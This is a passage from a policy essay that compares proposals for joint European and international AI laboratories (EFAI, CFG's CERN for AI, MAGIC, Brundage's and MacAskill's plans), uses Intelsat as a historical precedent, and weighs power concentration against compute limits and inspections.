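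The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Before then, the Commission has to approve its legal form, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which lets three or more EU states run a joint digital project. Paperjam's *IA* reports that the states also have to decide how much each will contribute. CERN's members settled this with a formula in their treaty, but EFAI's members may find it harder to agree once they discuss who gets the jobs.

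### A European laboratory thirty times the size

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a much bigger laboratory that would need an estimated €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, or about €10 billion to €12 billion a year. EFAI's private funding is €160 million a year. If EFAI's computing time is worth another €200 million a year, at an assumed price of €2 per GPU hour, the CFG laboratory's annual budget would be about 30 times as large.

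The CFG laboratory would have two tracks. One would work like ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded early work on the internet. Programme directors would choose a problem and pay universities and companies to work on it, with wide freedom over how to spend the money. In the other track, in-house teams would do work that needs tight security or a fast exchange of ideas. For example, a university might develop a way to detect deception in small models, and an in-house team could try it on the laboratory's largest model without the weights leaving the building.

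This would make it harder for a departing member to take a copy of the model. The in-house teams would still have the most valuable results, so members would have to agree on who may use them. Petropoulos and colleagues would give final control to a board of member countries, advised by two independent expert boards. The first members would be EU and EEA states and close research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later at a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology.

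Part of the laboratory's funding would come from licensing its technology and renting out its computers. Unlike CERN, which does not support itself by selling its research, the laboratory would have customers and therefore commercial competitors.

Both European plans are openly intended to help Europe compete. The Élysée's announcement refers to industrial competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and according to Telecompaper, EFAI is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. At the end of the summit where EFAI was launched, Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Petropoulos and colleagues want Europe to "compete at the frontier of AI innovation" and cite Stargate, a $100 billion American data-centre project, as a reason to strengthen Europe's own industry.

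Petropoulos and colleagues also include safety in their four research areas. The first is making AI systems reliable and understanding how they work internally, and they cite OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques will not scale to much more powerful systems. Good safety research could help every developer, including those outside Europe. But a laboratory that spent €10 billion a year might also catch up with the leaders and pressure them to be less cautious, as in Armstrong's model. EFAI is probably too small to have that effect soon.

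### One more European project

EFAI will be one of several publicly funded attempts to build advanced AI in Europe. In May 2026 Germany launched a €125 million programme to create leading AI laboratories in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). Its purpose, nearly the same as EFAI's, is to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies. Another European project, OpenEuroLLM (2025), received more than 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers, about a tenth of what EFAI expects each year. Germany and France are also setting up a joint AI centre through their research institutes DFKI and Inria to turn research into products faster, according to Elektroniknet's *DFKI und Inria gründen deutsch-französisches Zentrum für KI*.

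Some of Europe's other joint projects have different aims. The Commission has invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies and researchers could train models. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that 18 states are taking part and that up to €10 billion would be public money. In October 2026 the Commission also launched RAISE, a scheme through which companies donate models, computing power and data to scientists. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Mistral, Nvidia and Google DeepMind among the first donors. RAISE therefore gives scientists more American technology, even though another European project is trying to reduce dependence on it.

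The clearest overlap is between EFAI and the German programme. This overlap need not be wasteful if the laboratories compare plans and try different approaches, since nobody knows what, if anything, will replace today's language models.

So far, EFAI looks like an addition to Europe's existing AI research. Its founders' announcement says Europe must "continue to support its existing companies and startups" while launching the new laboratory, and none of the seven states appears to have cancelled a project of its own for it. If Germany merged its programme into EFAI, or if several states stopped training separate national models, that would be good evidence of less duplication. The start-ups EFAI is meant to produce would add to the competition within Europe.

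### Laboratories meant to end the race

A joint laboratory meant to end a race has to deal with the developers already in it. Goldstein and Salib would merge a leading company from the United States with one from China. Brundage would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project, which might be spread over several sites. It would start with a smaller coalition and grow.

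Brundage's plan could start without the two most hostile governments agreeing. But the coalition would itself be a competitor until it had overtaken everyone else, so both its members and the developers outside it would have a reason to hurry.

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes to ban competition by making one international laboratory, MAGIC, the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The states that signed its treaty would forbid all other advanced AI development on their territory, fund MAGIC together and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI, which is designed for particular tasks such as reading medical scans. MAGIC could take as long as it needed over safety because no lawful competitor could overtake it.

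Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether governments would accept such a ban or how they would enforce it, and these are the hardest questions. A ban needs a line between permitted and forbidden training, and the simplest is a limit on the amount of computation. If the treaty set that limit at 10²⁶ operations for any training run outside MAGIC, a developer would need about 96,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed for a month to reach it, and inspectors could hardly miss a data centre that size.

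But Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If that continues, a developer could reach the same capability after three years with 1/216 of the computing power, or about 450 H100s running for a month. Even if the requirement fell much more slowly, MAGIC's members would have to keep lowering the limit. Inspectors would have to check far more buildings, many of them used for ordinary work.

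MAGIC would also help slow the fall, because much of it comes from the companies whose research the treaty would stop. Researchers elsewhere might still find better methods, and a signatory's intelligence service might secretly use them.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, prefers a narrower monopoly. In Forethought's 2026 series on international AGI projects, MacAskill argues that some advanced AI, such as systems good at forecasting, would help people manage the dangers of the rest, so the joint project should control only the most dangerous kinds of development, above all AI that can do AI research by itself. MacAskill would have the United States lead the project with democratic allies.

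This would be easier for companies to accept, since they could keep improving most of their products. It would be harder to police than a simple limit on computing power, because a model that writes excellent software is useful to a bank but is also most of what a developer needs to automate AI research.

The main differences between the proposals are these:

| Proposal | Who joins | Existing AI companies | Who gets the results | What restrains outsiders |
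|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib | The United States and China | One leading company from each country merges into the laboratory | Both governments | The laboratory's lead |
| Brundage | A growing coalition of countries and companies | They may join, but their later role is open | Open | The coalition's lead, once it has one |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | States that sign a treaty | They may build only narrow AI | The signatories | A ban, in countries that sign |
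| MacAskill | The United States and democratic allies | They keep everything outside the restricted kinds of development | The members, in shares | Mainly the offer of a share in the benefits |

None of these proposals directly binds a powerful country that refuses to join. Members could refuse to sell it chips or chip-making machines, but China already faces such controls and has narrowed the gap despite them.

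### The satellite company that governments owned

Forethought thinks Intelsat is a better model for a joint AI project than CERN or the Manhattan Project. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites. Like advanced AI, satellites had military value but made most of their money from civilian customers.

In the early 1960s the United States was the only Western country that could launch communications satellites, and the telephone company AT&T had built one, Telstar. In 1962 Congress created a new company, Comsat, to represent the United States, rather than let AT&T turn Telstar into a private global network. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy up to half of Comsat's shares. AT&T became the largest shareholder, which gave it a large stake in the only global system.

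Eleven countries founded Intelsat in August 1964. Comsat, the American member, began with 61% of the ownership and votes, western European countries had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the rest. Important decisions needed the support of Comsat and of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. The United States could therefore block any important decision, but it needed some foreign support to pass one.

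Intelsat was able to launch its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after its founding, because Comsat had already ordered the satellite from an American manufacturer. A joint AI laboratory could similarly save years by starting with an existing company's models and staff. EFAI and the CFG laboratory would have to develop most of their models and recruit most of their staff.

The United States could have kept its satellite communications technology to itself, but it shared part of it because Comsat needed other countries to build ground stations at the other end of each call and connect them to their telephone networks, which most governments owned. An American AI company can sell a model in Germany with little help from the German telephone network, so Washington has less reason to share. But the United States depends on allies for the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced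 chips, and those allies could ask for a share of the results in return.

Intelsat reduced duplication, at least for a while. Its members used one network for international calls and television instead of building several. A treaty that came into force in 1973, when Intelsat had about 80 members, required them to consult Intelsat before setting up a separate international system that might harm its business. The treaty also limited any one member to 40% of the votes.

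It did less to reduce rivalry among members. American companies won most of the contracts at first, and European governments wanted an industry of their own. When France and Germany built two experimental Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed to launch them only if they were not used commercially. The French government already wanted an independent rocket, and this condition strengthened its case for one. Europe approved the Ariane rocket in 1973, and by the mid-1980s Ariane was winning many commercial launches from the Americans.

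The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat because it had its own satellites and because votes depended on investment, which gave the United States most of the votes. In 1971 it founded a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies. From 1978 the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow nevertheless used both an Intelsat link and a Soviet one, so neither government depended entirely on the other's equipment.

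Intelsat is therefore a much better precedent for a joint project among allies than for one that ends a race with an enemy. Satellite networks also had no equivalent of an AI that escapes human control, so a second network, though expensive, did not pose the danger to everybody that a second advanced AI project could.

### One project, one centre of power

In Forethought's analysis of a merged Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worry most that the project would concentrate power. If several companies have similar AI, none can easily use it to dominate the others. A single project would have no comparable rival in the West, and the government that controlled it might use it against political opponents.

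Competition also helps expose bad behaviour. An engineer who dislikes what one company is doing can move to another and tell people there about it. A customer who thinks a model is secretly biased can compare it with a competitor's. Both are much harder when there is only one developer and one model. A merger is also hard to reverse, because the leaders of the single project would have considerable power to resist a split.

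Hadshar and Davidson are not sure that a single project would be more secure either. Guards would have fewer buildings to protect, but spies would know where to look, and a successful theft would take everything. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because concentrating power is dangerous.

Supporters can reply that competition may also end with a single winner. A company that automated AI research a few months before its rivals might pull far ahead, and its chief executive would answer to shareholders. An international project would at least answer to several governments. This is a good argument for including several governments, but a weaker one for a project that the United States alone controls.

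Voting rules like Intelsat's would help, but they would not stop a host country from sending soldiers into the data centre. Members could also encrypt the weights and split the key so that, for example, any three of five countries had to agree before anyone could copy or run the model. This protection would be incomplete, because the model has to be decrypted on somebody's chips to run. Members might therefore put the chips in a country that could not defend them against the others, or divide them between countries so that no single site was enough.

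Separate projects with inspectors would avoid much of this problem. Several companies could remain, each with a limit on how fast it developed the most dangerous systems, and inspectors from the others could check compliance. The companies would still compete over products but less over the most dangerous systems, though more people would be able to break the rules.

### Should limits come before a laboratory?

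A critique on the online forum LessWrong argues that the versions of a CERN for AI that governments might realistically accept would do little for safety, and that enforceable limits on AI development should come first. EFAI fits the first claim well. Seven friendly governments could agree on it quickly because it requires nothing of American or Chinese developers and does not stop any European developer from going ahead.

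The proposals that would reduce competition more all depend on a limit on AI development. Without its ban, Hausenloy and colleagues' laboratory would be one more developer in the race, and would probably lose if it were cautious. The ban would remove most of the reason to hurry even if the laboratory were never built. On this view, governments should put their finite diplomatic effort into limits and inspections.

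One answer from defenders of a joint laboratory is that countries are more likely to accept a limit if they get something in return. Without a joint laboratory, a state that gave up its own advanced AI would have to trust foreign companies to keep selling to it on fair terms. A share in the laboratory would give it access to the technology and a vote on how others use it. Stafford and Trager's bargain works on the same principle.

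Supporters of a joint laboratory can also argue that nobody yet knows exactly what to limit. Kaplan's objection to a limit on pretraining loss shows how easily a reasonable measure can miss the most capable models. A laboratory with its own large computers could test proposed limits and train the inspectors. This would justify a laboratory for safety and verification research, such as the one Chatham House discusses, but not spending €10 billion a year to build the world's most capable model.

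Brundage's answer is to start with limited cooperation, so that a coalition could add members and duties as trust grew. CERN's early success helped it survive later arguments about money. But a laboratory does not automatically grow into a system of limits. Its staff and suppliers may come to depend on its expansion, and public laboratories seldom lobby for less research in their own field.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, gives another reason to be careful about a laboratory for allies only. Its point that racing leads to secrecy applies to a Western coalition as much as to a company. To keep its lead, the coalition would have to hide its best methods from China. Chinese officials would then find it hard to tell whether the coalition was using its lead to make AI safer or to gain a military advantage, and they would have good reason to plan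 for the second.

The coalition could reduce that fear by letting Chinese inspectors confirm how much computing power it was using and for what, without revealing its methods. China would have to accept similar inspections, or the coalition's members would worry that it was catching up in secret. Such an agreement would restrain both sides even if they never shared a laboratory, which is a strong argument for negotiating it first.
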